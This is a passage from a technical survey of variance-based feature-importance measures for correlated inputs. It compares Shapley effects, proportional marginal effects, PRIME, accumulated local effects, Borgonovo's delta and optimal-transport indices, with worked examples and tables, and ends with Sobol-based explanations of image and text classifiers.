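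Hooker and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it and reused the same forest, but low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. They warn that an analyst who selected features by the usual score might have kept temperature instead of the year. This result is harder to interpret because the new forest could have recovered much of temperature's information from related features such as the season.

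### The case against conditional averaging

Measures that keep to realistic combinations avoid extrapolation, but they can make important features look unimportant. Hooker and colleagues call this the compensation effect. In a linear model, the conditional score of $X_j$ is proportional to

$$\beta_j^2 \operatorname{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-j}),$$

so it shrinks as the other features predict $X_j$ better. With one correlated partner, it falls to 19% of its original size at a correlation of 0.9 and to 2% at 0.99, while the coefficient stays the same. In the simulation with ten features, the correct conditional score of $X_1$ is 0.033, which is below the 0.044 of $X_7$, a feature with half its coefficient.

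Hooker and colleagues still recommend conditional or retrained measures. Zhu and Apley disagree, and regard underestimating importance as "just as concerning" as extrapolation. They want a feature's score in a linear model to depend only on its own coefficient and variance. They argue that if $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a strong negative correlation, scores for the model $X_1 + X_2$ that had to sum to the variance of the predictions would be close to zero for both features, even though the prediction changes with each.

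The main concern is correlations that may not last. Suppose a factory has always raised temperature and pressure together, and the model is $X_1 + X_2$ with $\rho = 0.9$. Each setting has a total index of 0.05. If engineers start to choose the two settings independently, each will account for half of the variance. But the factory's old records would contain almost no cases of high temperature with low pressure, so a model fitted to them would be extrapolating when it made predictions for the new settings.

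## Which measures have been proposed for correlated features?

Suppose a credit score is $f = X_1 + 0.5X_2$, where $X_1$ is income and $X_2$ is the negative of spending. As in the savings example, both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $-0.9$. The variance of the predictions is $1 + 0.25 - 0.9 = 0.35$, which is less than the variance of income alone. The covariance term, $-0.9$, comes from both features together, and the measures proposed for correlated features differ mainly in their treatment of this term.

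### Generalised functional ANOVA

Averaging and subtracting produces a spurious interaction when the features of an additive function are correlated. In 2007, Hooker removed it by changing the definition of the pieces, building on work by Charles Stone from 1994. The pieces still add up to the prediction, but each piece must be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features. For example, an interaction between $X_1$ and $X_2$ must be uncorrelated with any function of $X_1$ alone or of $X_2$ alone. The main effects of different features may be correlated. When the features are independent, this rule gives the ordinary functional ANOVA.

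For the credit score, the pieces are simply $X_1$ and $0.5X_2$, with no interaction. A feature that the model ignores has no piece at all. The result for a real interaction may be more surprising. If both features are normal with correlation $\rho$, the product $X_1X_2$ becomes

$$X_1X_2 = \rho + a(X_1^2 - 1) + a(X_2^2 - 1) + f_{12}, \qquad a = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}.$$

At $\rho = 0.9$, the two main effects together account for 98.9% of the variance. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are then nearly equal, so their product is close to the square of either one, and a main effect can explain most of it. The rule assigns to the interaction only the variance that the main effects can't explain.

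Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, proved that the decomposition exists and is unique under a condition on the joint density. For any split of the features into two groups, the joint density must be at least some fixed fraction of what it would be if the groups were independent. The condition fails if some combinations of the features' values are impossible.

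To get shares that sum to 1, they use each piece's covariance with the whole prediction:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f_A, f)}{\operatorname{Var} f(X)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var} f_A + \sum_{B \ne A} \operatorname{Cov}(f_A, f_B)}{\operatorname{Var} f(X)}.$$

For the credit score, this gives income a share of $0.55/0.35 = 157\%$ and spending a share of $-0.20/0.35 = -57\%$. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) splits a first-order share into two parts, one of them due to dependence on other features. With the variance and covariance terms above, spending gets 71% from its own variance and $-129\%$ from its covariance with income. The negative total makes sense here because spending offsets income and so reduces the differences between customers' scores, but we can't read it as a percentage of anything.

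Interactions can also have negative shares. Enouen and Liu, who use the pieces from averaging and subtracting, say that an interaction shows synergy if its share is positive and redundancy if its share is negative. They point out that a single share mixes the two, so a small value might result from strong synergy and strong redundancy cancelling out.

The decomposition has been hard to compute, because the definition only says which conditions the pieces must satisfy. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* now gives explicit building blocks for continuous features with a bounded range. For a set $A$ of features, each block is a product of polynomials $\phi_j$, one for each feature in $A$, divided by the joint density $p_A$ of those features. Each polynomial integrates to zero over its feature's range. If $g$ is any function of a smaller set of the same features, then

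$$E\left[\frac{\prod_{j \in A} \phi_j(X_j)}{p_A(X_A)} \, g\right] = \int \prod_{j \in A} \phi_j(x_j) \, g \; dx_A = 0.$$

The density cancels, and the integral is zero because $g$ lacks at least one feature in $A$, and that feature's polynomial integrates to zero. A program can then fit the blocks' coefficients to the model's predictions by least squares, using only existing rows. For 10 features, a fit with main effects and pairs, using polynomials up to degree five, has 1,176 coefficients.

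The program also has to estimate the densities, and there is no theory yet of how large the resulting errors are. In tests on six real datasets, the worst violation of the condition on the pieces was below 0.1 on a cosine-based scale where 0 means no violation. The method also requires the density to be bounded away from zero throughout the box of possible values, and two nearly identical features would not meet this requirement.

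For categorical features, Ferrere and colleagues found an exact solution that works even when some combinations of categories are impossible, although the decomposition is no longer unique in that case. It requires solving a system with one unknown per combination, which they consider practical for up to about 10,000 combinations. Ten features with three categories each already have 59,049. For larger problems, we can compute only the main effects and treat everything else as a remainder.

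### Shapley effects

Shapley effects always divide the variance into non-negative shares. They use a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Owen applied the method to explained variance in 2014, and Song, Nelson and Staum recommended it for dependent features in 2016.

We add the features one at a time, in some order, and record how much each one raises the closed index, which is the share of variance that the features added so far explain together. We then average over all $d!$ orders:

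$$\mathrm{Sh}_j = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \left( S^{\mathrm{clo}}_{B_j(\pi) \cup \{j\}} - S^{\mathrm{clo}}_{B_j(\pi)} \right),$$

where $B_j(\pi)$ is the set of features that come before $X_j$ in the order $\pi$. An extra feature can't lower the explained variance, so no score is negative. In every order the gains add up to 1, and so do their averages.

Two features can be added in only two orders. A feature adds its first-order index if it comes first and its total index if it comes second, so its Shapley effect is the average of the two. For income in the credit score, the first-order index is 0.86 and the total index is 0.54, so the Shapley effect is 0.70. For spending, the indices are 0.46 and 0.14, so it is 0.30. In the earlier function $X_1 + 2X_2X_3$ with independent features, $X_2$ and $X_3$ share their interaction equally, so the Shapley effects of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 0.2,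 0.4 and 0.4.

Because the gains rely on conditional averaging, a feature can get credit without being in the model. Let $f = X_1$, and let $X_2$ have a correlation of $\rho$ with $X_1$. If $X_1$ comes first, it gains 1 and $X_2$ gains nothing. If $X_2$ comes first, it gains $\rho^2$ and leaves $1 - \rho^2$ for $X_1$. The Shapley effects are therefore

$$\mathrm{Sh}_1 = 1 - \frac{\rho^2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Sh}_2 = \frac{\rho^2}{2}.$$

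At $\rho = 0.9$, the unused feature gets 0.405. If a dataset contains $p$ perfectly correlated features, each gets $1/p$, even if the formula uses only two of them. The share of any real cause would then shrink with each redundant column in the dataset.

Some researchers want to give credit to features that the model does not use. Mase and colleagues studied COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Race is not one of its inputs, but an auditor still needs to know whether its predictions vary with race. Mase and colleagues measured this with a related Shapley method for individual predictions that uses only observed rows. They acknowledged that crediting unused features is controversial.

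Monteiro and colleagues add that Shapley effects can't distinguish interaction from dependence. For example, both features score 0.5 in $X_1X_2$ when they are independent, and also in $X_1 + X_2$ at any correlation other than $-1$. The exact calculation requires a closed index for every set of features, or over a million indices for 20 features. Averaging over a random sample of feature orderings reduces the number of indices needed.

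### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues proposed proportional marginal effects (PME) in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) to stop unused features from getting credit. Like Shapley effects, PME averages gains over all orders of the features, but it uses total indices instead of closed ones and gives the orders unequal weights. Using total indices would not change Shapley effects by itself, since it only reverses the orders. Each order's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the product of the total indices of the sets formed by adding features one at a time, from the first feature alone up to all the features.

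If a feature has a tiny total index, the orders that start with it therefore get almost all the weight, and in those orders it gains only that tiny index. With two features, the result simplifies to

$$\mathrm{PME}_1 = \frac{T_1}{T_1 + T_2}.$$

An unused feature has a total index of zero, so its PME is zero however strongly it is correlated with the others. In a linear model with two features, both total indices contain the same factor, $1 - \rho^2$, which cancels, so the first feature's PME is $\beta_1^2/(\beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2)$ at every correlation. For the credit score, this gives 0.8 for income and 0.2 for spending.

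Cho and Joseph compare the two measures on

$$f = X_1 + X_2 + 0.001X_3,$$

where $X_3$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$ and $X_2$ is independent of both. The Shapley effect of $X_3$ is 0.2028, and its PME is 0.0000005. Most of the Shapley credit for $X_3$ comes at the expense of $X_1$, which gets about 0.30, while $X_2$ gets 0.50 with the same coefficient. PME gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ about 0.50 each.

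This case also shows why removing unused features before computing Shapley effects doesn't solve the problem. The model does use $X_3$, though only slightly, so correct feature selection would keep it.

PME can be unstable when features are nearly identical. If $f = X_1$ and the correlation with $X_2$ is 0.999, PME assigns 1 to $X_1$ and 0 to $X_2$. If $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, both total indices are zero, and PME's rule for this case assigns 0.5 to each feature. When the correlation is just below 1, the allocation depends on total indices close to zero, so small estimation errors can change it completely. PME also requires a total index for every set of features, so the computation needed to calculate it exactly grows as fast as for Shapley effects.

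### PRIME

In October 2026, Cho and Joseph introduced PRIME (proportional inclusive marginal effects), which estimates PME from noisy measurements of an outcome $Y$. Noise adds to the variance that remains when we know the other features, so an unadjusted total index is positive even for an irrelevant feature. Noise also makes estimates uncertain, so they are rarely exactly zero for irrelevant features.

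PRIME first selects features by repeatedly adding the one that increases the explained variance most, until no gain exceeds a margin for sampling error. It then drops any feature whose removal would reduce the explained variance by no more than that margin. Finally, it subtracts the variance that remains when all the selected features are known, which should be mostly noise, and computes PME for those features. All other features get an importance of zero. Selecting 5 of 10 features reduces the number of feature sets from 1,024 to 32, counting the empty set.

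Nearest-neighbour estimates of the remaining variance are too high when the mean of $Y$ changes within a neighbourhood, so PRIME fits a straight line or plane to each neighbourhood and uses the variance around it. For a mean of $u + u^2$ with $u$ spread evenly between $-0.3$ and $0.3$, this reduces the excess from about 0.031 to 0.0007.

Cho and Joseph tested PRIME on Friedman's function with five relevant features and five irrelevant ones that were each correlated with a relevant one. They compared it with an existing PME estimator from the R package sensitivity, adjusted for noise. The error in the table is half the sum of the absolute errors in the scores, divided by the total importance and averaged over 30 datasets.

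| Rows | Correlation | PRIME | PRIME without selection | Existing PME estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.644 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.103 | 0.134 | 0.748 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.080 | 0.741 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.843 |

Most of the improvement persists without selection, so it comes mainly from better estimates of the remaining variance. The existing estimator did poorly even with uncorrelated features, and some of its scores were negative.

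They also analysed 1,030 measurements of concrete strength, replacing the amount of water with the ratio of water to binder, which engineers know to be important. In repeated samples of 824 rows, PRIME ranked this ratio and the concrete's age as the top two features, while the existing estimator usually gave the ratio little importance. The result is encouraging, but we don't know the correct scores, and the ratio is computed using the amounts of cement, slag and ash.

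PRIME works only for continuous outcomes, and its theory assumes that there is a single smallest set of features that determines the mean outcome. If two features are exact copies, the selection can keep either one and assign it all the importance.

### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) curves, which Apley and Zhu introduced in 2020, take a different approach. They show how the prediction changes with a feature, like a PD curve, but use only small changes to real rows. For a smooth model, the curve is

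$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(t) = \int_{t_{\min}}^{t} E\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial X_j} \,\middle|\, X_j = z\right] dz - c,$$

where the constant $c$ makes its mean zero. To estimate it, a program divides the range of $X_j$ into intervals with about the same number of rows. For each row, it predicts the outcome with $X_j$ at the lower and upper ends of the row's interval and takes the difference. It averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right. This takes two predictions per row for each feature and also works for step functions such as random forests.

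We can compute the ALE curve for the three flats from the first section. Flat B has two rooms and is 1 km out. Removing one room lowers its predicted rent from 8 to 6, so going from one room to two adds 2. Flat C has three rooms and is 2 km out. Removing one room lowers its predicted rent from 7 to 6, so going from two rooms to three adds 1. Before centring, the ALE curve is therefore 0, 2 and 3 for one, two and three rooms. Its standard deviation is 1.25, compared with 1.63 for the PD curve and 0.47 for FIRM.

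The group means fall from 8 to 7 between two and three rooms because the largest flat is farther out. ALE compares each flat only with a slightly smaller flat in the same place, so the distance cancels out. Unlike the PD curve, it also doesn't need a prediction for a three-room flat in the centre.

Zhu and Apley use the variance of the ALE curve over the data as a main-effect score, and report the standard deviation. If the model is a function of $X_j$ plus a function of the other features, the ALE curve equals the first function up to a constant. The variances for the credit score are therefore 1 for income and 0.25 for spending at any correlation, and an unused feature gets zero.

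ALE separates the effects less cleanly when features interact. For $X_1X_2$ with a correlation of 0.9, the average slope for $X_1$ at $X_1 = z$ is $0.9z$, so the ALE curve is a parabola with a variance of 0.405. The PD curve is flat, the generalised ANOVA gives a main effect with a variance of 0.49, and the conditional mean has a variance of 1.62. The four definitions agree when the features are independent, but when they are correlated, there is no neutral way to decide how much of a product is a main effect.

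### Total effects along paths

An ALE curve can be flat if a feature raises some predictions and lowers others. In December 2025, Zhu and Apley proposed a total-effect score for this case. They keep the differences within each interval separate instead of averaging them, and link them into paths with one row from each interval. Adding up the differences along each path gives a curve, somewhat like an ICE curve built from small steps. They set all the curves to zero at a common point, chosen to minimise the variance, then compute the variance of the heights over all paths and all values of $X_j$.

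Take their example of two independent features, uniform between 0 and 1, with

$$f = X_1 + X_2 + 2(X_1 - 0.5)(X_2 - 0.5).$$

The slope for $X_1$ is $2X_2$. If each path links rows with similar values of $X_2$, the curves are nearly straight lines with slopes between 0 and 2. With enough data, their variance is 0.111, compared with 0.083 for the main effect. Without the interaction, all the curves would be the same and both scores would be 0.083.

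The scores depend on how we link the rows. The simplest method ranks the differences within each interval and links those with the same rank across intervals. But if the model's predictions are jagged, as in a random forest, this puts all the upward errors on the same paths and inflates the score.

Their second method joins rows that have similar values of the features that interact with $X_j$. It works as follows:

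1. Start with one group that contains the rows from all the intervals.
2. For each of the other features, split the group's rows within every interval at that feature's median. Compare the average change in prediction in the two halves, and add up the absolute gaps over the intervals.
3. Keep the split with the largest total gap, which usually involves a feature that interacts strongly with $X_j$.
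4. Repeat this for each new group until it has one row per interval. Those rows form a path.

Zhu and Apley prove that the total score is at least as large as the main-effect score, and that the two are equal only if $X_j$ has no interactions. They also admit that the gap between the scores is an imperfect measure of interaction strength, because it depends on the choice of paths.

The path-based scores were tested against permutation importance and averaged squared SHAP values, both with marginal averaging. The first test used 200 rows, two nearly identical features and the true function $X_1 + X_2^2$, whose two parts have standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.30. It trained 100 neural networks, each on new data. The path-based scores with connected rows averaged 0.289 and 0.308. The typical gap between the two features' scores was 0.05 for this method, 0.14 for permutation importance and 0.13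 for SHAP. The most extreme pair of scores was 0.689 and 0.005 for SHAP, compared with 0.202 and 0.379 for the path-based method.

The second test had 10,000 rows and four features. $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ had equally large main effects, $X_1$ and $X_2$ also interacted, and $X_4$ had no effect. The correlation between $X_2$ and $X_3$ was 0.9. A good total score should rank $X_1$ and $X_2$ equal first, then $X_3$, then $X_4$. The three scores have different scales, so only the rankings are comparable.

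| | ALE paths, neural network | ALE paths, random forest | Permutation, neural network | Permutation, random forest | SHAP, neural network | SHAP, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1.63 | 1.69 | 2.31 | 2.29 | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| $X_2$ | 1.63 | 1.65 | 2.32 | 1.87 | 1.34 | 1.05 |
| $X_3$ | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.58 | 2.01 | 1.13 | 1.37 |
| $X_4$ | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

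All the scores gave the right ranking for the neural network. For the random forest, permutation ranked $X_3$ above $X_2$ and SHAP ranked $X_3$ first, although the forest predicted new data from the same distribution about as well as the network. The forest was much less accurate on data with independent features, so extrapolation probably caused these rankings. Joining the rows by rank instead raised the forest's score for $X_3$ from 1.24 to 1.77, so the choice of paths also affects the score.

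The tests give convincing evidence about extrapolation, but they can't show which measure is right in principle. Their target was the variance of each feature's own terms, which is what ALE is designed to measure. Zhu and Apley left out conditional measures such as Shapley effects because they consider them inappropriate for this purpose.

They also analysed 17,333 hours of bicycle rentals, using a neural network to predict the logarithm of the rental count. The working-day feature had a main-effect score of 0.09 and a total score of 0.56. The difference came mostly from an interaction with the hour, since the morning and evening peaks disappear on days off. On a laptop, the path-based score with connected rows took about 3 seconds per feature in the larger examples. Permutation with 50 shuffles took 10 seconds to a minute, and SHAP took 12 to 40 minutes.

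### Dividing up the covariance

In a linear model with two features of variance 1, it seems natural to score each feature by the variance of its own term, $\operatorname{Var}(\beta_jX_j) = \beta_j^2$. It also seems natural for the scores to sum to the variance of the predictions. But that variance also contains the covariance term, $2\rho\beta_1\beta_2$, so no score can do both unless this term is zero. Without dividing by the total variance, the measures that sum to $\operatorname{Var} f(X)$ give $X_1$ the following scores:

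$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Covariance share:} \quad & \beta_1^2 + \rho\beta_1\beta_2 \\
\text{Shapley effect:} \quad & \beta_1^2 + \rho\beta_1\beta_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2(\beta_2^2 - \beta_1^2) \\
\text{PME:} \quad & \beta_1^2 + 2\rho\beta_1\beta_2 \cdot \frac{\beta_1^2}{\beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2}
\end{aligned}$$

The covariance share gives each feature half of the covariance term. The Shapley effect does the same and then moves some variance from the feature with the larger coefficient to the other one. PME divides the covariance term in proportion to the squared coefficients. ALE leaves it out. For the credit score, the results are:

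| | Income | Spending | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance share | 0.55 | −0.20 | 0.35 |
| Shapley effect | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| PME | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| ALE variance | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

A lender dividing up the current variation in its customers' scores needs a measure that sums to 0.35 and must choose a rule for the covariance. If the link between income and spending might change, ALE variances are more useful because they depend only on the model and how much each feature varies. Zhu and Apley prefer this property but accept that the choice could depend on the application.

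The next table compares these measures with the earlier ones, assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others. The fourth column applies to a linear model, and the last shows whether the measure can avoid unrealistic combinations of features.

| Measure | Zero for unused features | Never negative | Sums to $\operatorname{Var} f(X)$ | Equals $\operatorname{Var}(\beta_jX_j)$ | Positive for every feature used | Stays near the data |
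|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared PD spread | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Squared FIRM | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Total index × $\operatorname{Var} f(X)$ | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Covariance share | yes | no | yes, with interactions | no | no | yes |
| Shapley effect | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| PME | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| ALE variance | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
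| Path-based ALE total | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

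## How far do the results depend on the input distribution and the output scale?

All the measures in that table depend on the distribution of the features and the scale of the predictions, so changing either one can change the scores even if the model stays the same. The distribution often comes from data on the population we care about, but in other uses, such as explaining one photograph, the analyst has to invent it.

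### The range of a feature

If the model is $f = X_1 + X_2$ and the features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each has a variance of 1/12 and accounts for half of the variance of the predictions. If $X_2$ is uniform between 0 and 2 instead, its variance quadruples to 4/12 and its share rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

A wider input range can also make interactions more important. Let $f = X_1X_2$, where the features are independent with mean 1 and standard deviation $c$. Each main effect has variance $c^2$ and the interaction has variance $c^4$, so the interaction's share of the total variance is $c^2/(2 + c^2)$. This is 0.5% for $c = 0.1$, 33% for $c = 1$ and 67% for $c = 2$.

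Borgonovo (2007), in *A New Uncertainty Importance Measure*, found the same effect in a reliability model that sums ten products of three features each. With the features' error factor, which sets how widely they spread, at 2, the first-order indices summed to 94%, so the model looked almost additive. Raising the error factor to 6 reduced the sum to 57%.

An analyst who is unsure of the distribution can recompute the indices for other distributions without calling the model again. If a new distribution makes some rows twice as likely, we give them twice the weight. The hard part is choosing which distributions to try. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, search for the changes that affect the total indices most:

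1. Fit a regression tree to the predictions, which divides the feature space into boxes with at least 50 sampled rows each.
2. For each box, estimate whether more probability there would raise or lower the index.
3. Add probability to the boxes that raise the index and remove some from the others, or do the reverse.
4. Recompute all the indices with the new weights, and discard changes that increase any index's relative sampling error by more than half.

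The test function was $1.5X_1 + 1.25X_2 + X_3$, with independent uniform features whose total Sobol indices are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. The change to the input distribution with the largest overall effect lowered all three indices but kept their relative sizes, probably because it made the features correlated. Another change lowered the first index and raised the other two.

They also applied it to the Lorenz system, a simple model of atmospheric convection, with six uncertain features. Two features clearly mattered most, but their indices and relative importance were uncertain. One starting value had little influence under any of the changes. In a second run, they gave this starting value a density close to zero at one end of its range. The tree never split on this feature, so the method could make only tiny changes to the distribution, and every index looked robust. They had to refine the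 boxes by hand.

Reweighting can't show what happens at feature values missing from the sample. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) therefore suggests starting with a wide range for each feature, with more probability near the best guess, and then testing changes to that distribution.

### Rare features

Even with the right distribution, the score of a rare feature can be surprising. Suppose 1% of patients have a mutation that raises the predicted risk by 5 times the standard deviation of the rest of the model, and that the mutation is independent of the other features. If the rest of the model has variance 1, the mutation contributes a variance of $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 5^2 \approx 0.25$, so its share of the total is $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$.

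For a patient with the mutation, it probably matters more than all the other features combined, yet those features account for 80% of the variance. The mutation's share would be 0.25% if one patient in 10,000 had it, and 86% in a specialist clinic where half of the patients had it. Its effect on a patient who has it is the same in all three cases, so it helps to report the size of that effect next to the share.

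### Probabilities and log-odds

Many classifiers add up the features' effects on the logarithm of the odds and then convert the result to a probability. Such a model has no interactions in log-odds but usually has some in probabilities. Suppose a lender's model predicts default from two independent yes-or-no features, each present in half of the customers:

$$\text{log-odds} = b + 4X_1 + 4X_2.$$

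In log-odds, each feature accounts for half of the variance, whatever $b$ is. In probabilities, the result depends on $b$:

| $b$ | Risk with neither feature | Risk with one | Risk with both | Share of each main effect | Share of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.982 | 50% | 0% |
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 39% | 21% |
| −8 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 35% | 30% |

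With $b = -8$, the first feature raises default risk by less than 2 percentage points for a customer without the second feature, and by 48 points for a customer with it. If defaults became rarer across the population, the interaction would become stronger even if the two coefficients stayed the same.

A change of output scale can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the logarithm of a house price is $X_1 + X_2$, where $X_1$ is normal with variance 1 and $X_2$ is $-1.1$ or $+1.1$ with equal probability. On the log scale, the first-order indices are 0.45 and 0.55, so $X_2$ ranks first. For the price itself, they are 0.50 and 0.19, so $X_1$ ranks first. The ranking by total indices reverses too. This happens because converting logarithms to prices stretches the high values of $X_1$, while $X_2$ multiplies the price by at most $e^{1.1} \approx 3$. An analyst should therefore compute the indices on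 the scale that matters for the decision, which for a buyer is probably the price itself.

### Skewed predictions

A few extreme predictions can dominate the variance because it squares each prediction's distance from the mean. Borgonovo, Castaings and Tarantola (2012), in *Moment Independent Importance Measures*, multiply five independent features whose logarithms are normal with variance 1. By symmetry, the five are equally important. Each has a first-order index of 0.2 for the logarithm of the product but only 0.012 for the product itself, where interactions account for 94% of the variance.

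The largest 1% of these products contribute about 98% of the mean square. The Sobol indices therefore mostly describe which inputs determine the size of a few enormous values, and we would need a very large sample to estimate the indices. Some distributions have such heavy tails that their variance is infinite, and then the indices don't exist.

Borgonovo's delta avoids this problem by comparing whole distributions. We group the cases by $X_j$, as in the law of total variance, and measure the area between the density of the predictions in each group, $p_{X_j}$, and the density of all predictions, $p$. Delta is half of the average area:

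$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{2} E\left[\int \left|p(y) - p_{X_j}(y)\right| dy\right].$$

This measure lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 if the predictions have the same distribution in every group. For the five features above, it is 0.160 for both the product and its logarithm. Taking logarithms changes the predictions' values but not their order, so the overlap between the groups stays the same.

Borgonovo compared delta with Sobol indices on a version of the Ishigami function with the coefficient 5 instead of 7:

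| | Delta | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| $X_2$ | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| $X_3$ | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Some of these estimates are rough (the exact total index of $X_1$, for example, is 0.71), but the reason for the different rankings seems clear. $X_1$ has very large effects when $X_3$ is near the ends of its range, but in half of all cases it moves the prediction by at most 1.6 in either direction. Variance gives the large effects much more weight than delta does. Delta also detects $X_3$, which has no main effect but changes the spread of the predictions.

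### Distances between distributions

Delta measures how much two distributions overlap but ignores how far apart they are. *Global Sensitivity Analysis Via Optimal Transport* (Borgonovo, Figalli and colleagues, 2024) introduced optimal-transport indices, which also take distance into account. If we think of each distribution as a pile of sand, the index measures the least effort needed to turn the pile for all predictions into the pile for one group, where the effort of moving a grain is the square of the distance it moves.

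For a single numeric prediction, the cheapest plan matches the lowest values in one distribution with the lowest in the other, and so on upwards. If $Q(u)$ is the prediction at quantile $u$ among all cases and $Q_{X_j}(u)$ is the same quantile within a group, the index is

$$\iota_j = \frac{E\left[\int_0^1 \left(Q(u) - Q_{X_j}(u)\right)^2 du\right]}{2\operatorname{Var} f(X)}.$$

The index is 0 if and only if the prediction is independent of $X_j$, and 1 if and only if $X_j$ determines it. Chiani, Borgonovo and colleagues (2025), in *gsaot*, explain that it splits into three parts. For a single prediction, these are

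$$\iota_j = \frac{S_j}{2} + \frac{E\left[(\sigma - \sigma_{X_j})^2\right]}{2\operatorname{Var} f(X)} + \text{shape},$$

where $\sigma$ and $\sigma_{X_j}$ are the standard deviations of all predictions and of those in a group. The first part measures changes in the mean, the second changes in the spread, and the third any other change. For $X_3$ in the usual Ishigami function, the first part is 0 and the second is about 0.07.

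The choice of distance can matter a lot. For example, let $f = X_1 + 20X_2$, where $X_1$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability and $X_2$ is 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise.

| | First-order index | Delta | Optimal-transport index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

Learning $X_1$ always rules out half of the possible predictions, so its delta is 0.50. Learning $X_2$ usually tells us only that the prediction isn't one of the rare values near 20. The optimal-transport index agrees with the Sobol index here because moving 1% of the probability a distance of 20 adds a lot to the index. Using the whole distribution therefore doesn't by itself reduce the influence of extreme predictions.

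If a lender only checks whether the score is above 0, we can apply the Sobol index to that yes-or-no decision. The first-order index is then 0.98 for $X_1$ and 0.01 for $X_2$. The Cramér–von Mises index averages such indices over all possible thresholds, giving more weight to thresholds that lie where predictions are common and that split them evenly. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) uses both kinds of index to measure fairness. The first-order index of an approval decision with respect to ethnicity is zero exactly when all ethnic groups have the same approval rate.

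Measures that compare whole distributions are still well defined when features are correlated. But they group cases by a feature's observed value, as FIRM does, so they can assign importance to a feature that the model ignores.

They also need more data than a comparison of means. Chiani and colleagues recommend at least 100 rows per group for samples of 100 to 10,000 rows, and suggest adding a random feature that has no effect, to measure the score that noise alone produces. They tested this on 2,000 simulations of an insect population over 150 months, with the whole time series as the output. Two of the ten features had indices of 0.58 and 0.22, and the other eight had indices between 0.026 and 0.041, most of them no higher than the random feature's score. *Which modelling choices shape your interpolation map?* (2026) uses the same kind of noise threshold to identify which modelling choices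 affect a map of sulfate in groundwater.

The analyst's settings can matter a lot. *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index* (2019) found that the settings of PAWN, another measure that compares whole distributions, interact in ways that are hard to control. Even with the best settings, PAWN might fail to distinguish a feature that acts through interactions from one that has no effect.

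### Explaining a single image

A photograph has no natural distribution of alternatives, so Fel and colleagues create one by fading its regions at random. They divide the picture into an 11 by 11 grid, which gives 121 features. Each feature is a number $m$ between 0 and 1, and each pixel in the region becomes

$$m \times \text{original value} + (1 - m) \times \text{baseline},$$

where the baseline may be black. With 32 rows per matrix, the pick-freeze design takes $32 \times (121 + 2) = 3{,}936$ calls to the classifier. The program then displays the total indices as a heat map over the picture.

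The results apply only to this picture and this way of fading it. With a black baseline, for example, a region that is already black looks the same at every value of $m$, so its total index is zero even if the classifier recognises a black cat by its fur.

The method did well on standard tests. In one, researchers check whether the pixel ranked most important lies inside a box drawn by hand around the object. On the COCO photographs with a ResNet50 classifier, this happened 57.3% of the time, compared with 54.7% for RISE, the leading earlier black-box method. The method took 6.4 seconds to produce a heat map, while RISE took 13.2. Another test replaces the most important pixels with grey and measures how quickly the classifier's score falls, so lower numbers are better. On a ResNet50V2 classifier, the method scored 0.121, RISE scored 0.127, and a random order scored 0.235. Integrated gradients,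 which needs access to the network's internals, scored 0.123.

The invented input distribution affected the results in experiments on text. To explain how a classifier judged a film review, the program removed each word with a probability of one half. In a test that deletes the most important words first, where lower scores are better, the better of two versions scored 0.598 on the language model BERT, compared with 0.531 for removing one word at a time. When the program removed far fewer words, its score improved to 0.527. Fel and colleagues explain that removing half of a review often removes the words that support the classifier's decision.

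The distribution also affects how strong the interactions seem. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 if two words are both present and 0 otherwise. If we keep each word independently with probability $q$, the interaction's share of the variance is $(1-q)/(1+q)$. This is 33% when $q = 0.5$ and 2.6% when $q = 0.95$.

Later work moved from regions to concepts, which are patterns such as fur or wheels that a program finds in the network's internal activity. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes CRAFT, which extracts such concepts and estimates how much each one matters. The 2023 paper that introduced CRAFT uses total Sobol indices for this estimate and randomly scales the concepts instead of fading regions. If the class score is a weighted sum of the concepts and the scaling factors are independent with equal variance, each index is proportional to the square of that concept's contribution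 to the score.

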